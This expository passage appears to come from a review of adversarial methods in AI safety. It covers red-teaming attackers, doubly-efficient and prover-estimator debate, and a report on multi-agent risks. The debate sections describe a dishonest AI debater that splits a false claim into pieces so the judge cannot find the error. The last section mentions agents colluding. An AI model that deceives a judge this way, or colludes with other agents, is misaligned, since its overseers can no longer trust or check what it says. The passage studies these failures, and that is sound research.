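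Go is an easier case than a chatbot in most respects, so these failures are a reason to doubt claims that a language model is safe because the attacker it was trained against can no longer break it. A more convincing test is to freeze the finished model and have someone else train a new attacker against it, with a stated budget so that readers know how much effort went into the attack.

### Debate as a game

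Red teaming depends on a judge that can recognise a bad answer. For some questions, such as whether a very long program has a hidden fault, checking the answer may take more time or skill than any person has. Debate has been proposed for these cases. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge, and one wins if the other loses. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, which would make honesty the best strategy.

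Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed a version called doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In its simplest form, one debater writes out a long calculation, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A human judge then needs to check only one step of a million-step calculation, provided that the opponent can find the error. The method is called doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

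A dishonest debater can get around this by splitting a false claim into many smaller ones so that neither side can tell which is wrong. The honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't show where it is. The same three researchers address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

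Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, but similar claims are true 90% of the time. A prover that labels the estimate too low gains the difference, 0.2, on average. If the estimate is accurate, the prover gains nothing on average, whether it chooses "too low" or "too high". The estimator therefore only needs probabilities that the prover can't show to be systematically wrong, and doesn't have to find the false claim.

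This works only if tiny errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. An estimator would have to tell 99% from 100% to judge such an argument, so the researchers' guarantee assumes more stable arguments.

Piliouras also co-wrote alpha-Rank, but the 2025 proof uses different methods. One central step shows that, at each level of the debate, replacing the true answers with the estimator's predictions changes the prover's expected reward by less than a small amount $\delta$. The researchers then add up these errors over all the rounds. With ten rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the total is less than 0.1. This reasoning comes from probability and complexity theory and involves no payoff table, population of policies or ranking.

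Debate shares with PSRO and DeepNash the more general idea of training opponents with opposed payoffs. It therefore has the same weakness as the theorems about red teaming. A proof that an honest debater can win doesn't show that training will find the winning strategy, or the dishonest strategies the honest debater needs to practise against.

### Safety agendas for many agents

Red teaming and debate put two models in opposition, but AI agents that work for different people will often have partly shared interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) examines how such agents can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation organised the report after discussions with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. The two drivers who learned to keep to different sides of the road are a simple example of failing to coordinate.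 Correlated equilibria and joint PSRO are more relevant to such problems than DeepNash, whose guarantees hold only when two players have opposed interests.

This field has some personal and financial links to research on game-playing programs. The report thanks Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus and ReBeL, for discussions. The Cooperative AI Foundation also helped fund Self-RedTeam, whose creators thank Marc Lanctot, a co-author of OpenSpiel and PSRO, for his feedback. These links show that researchers in the two fields talk to each other, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment like Ma and colleagues', which used PSRO itself.
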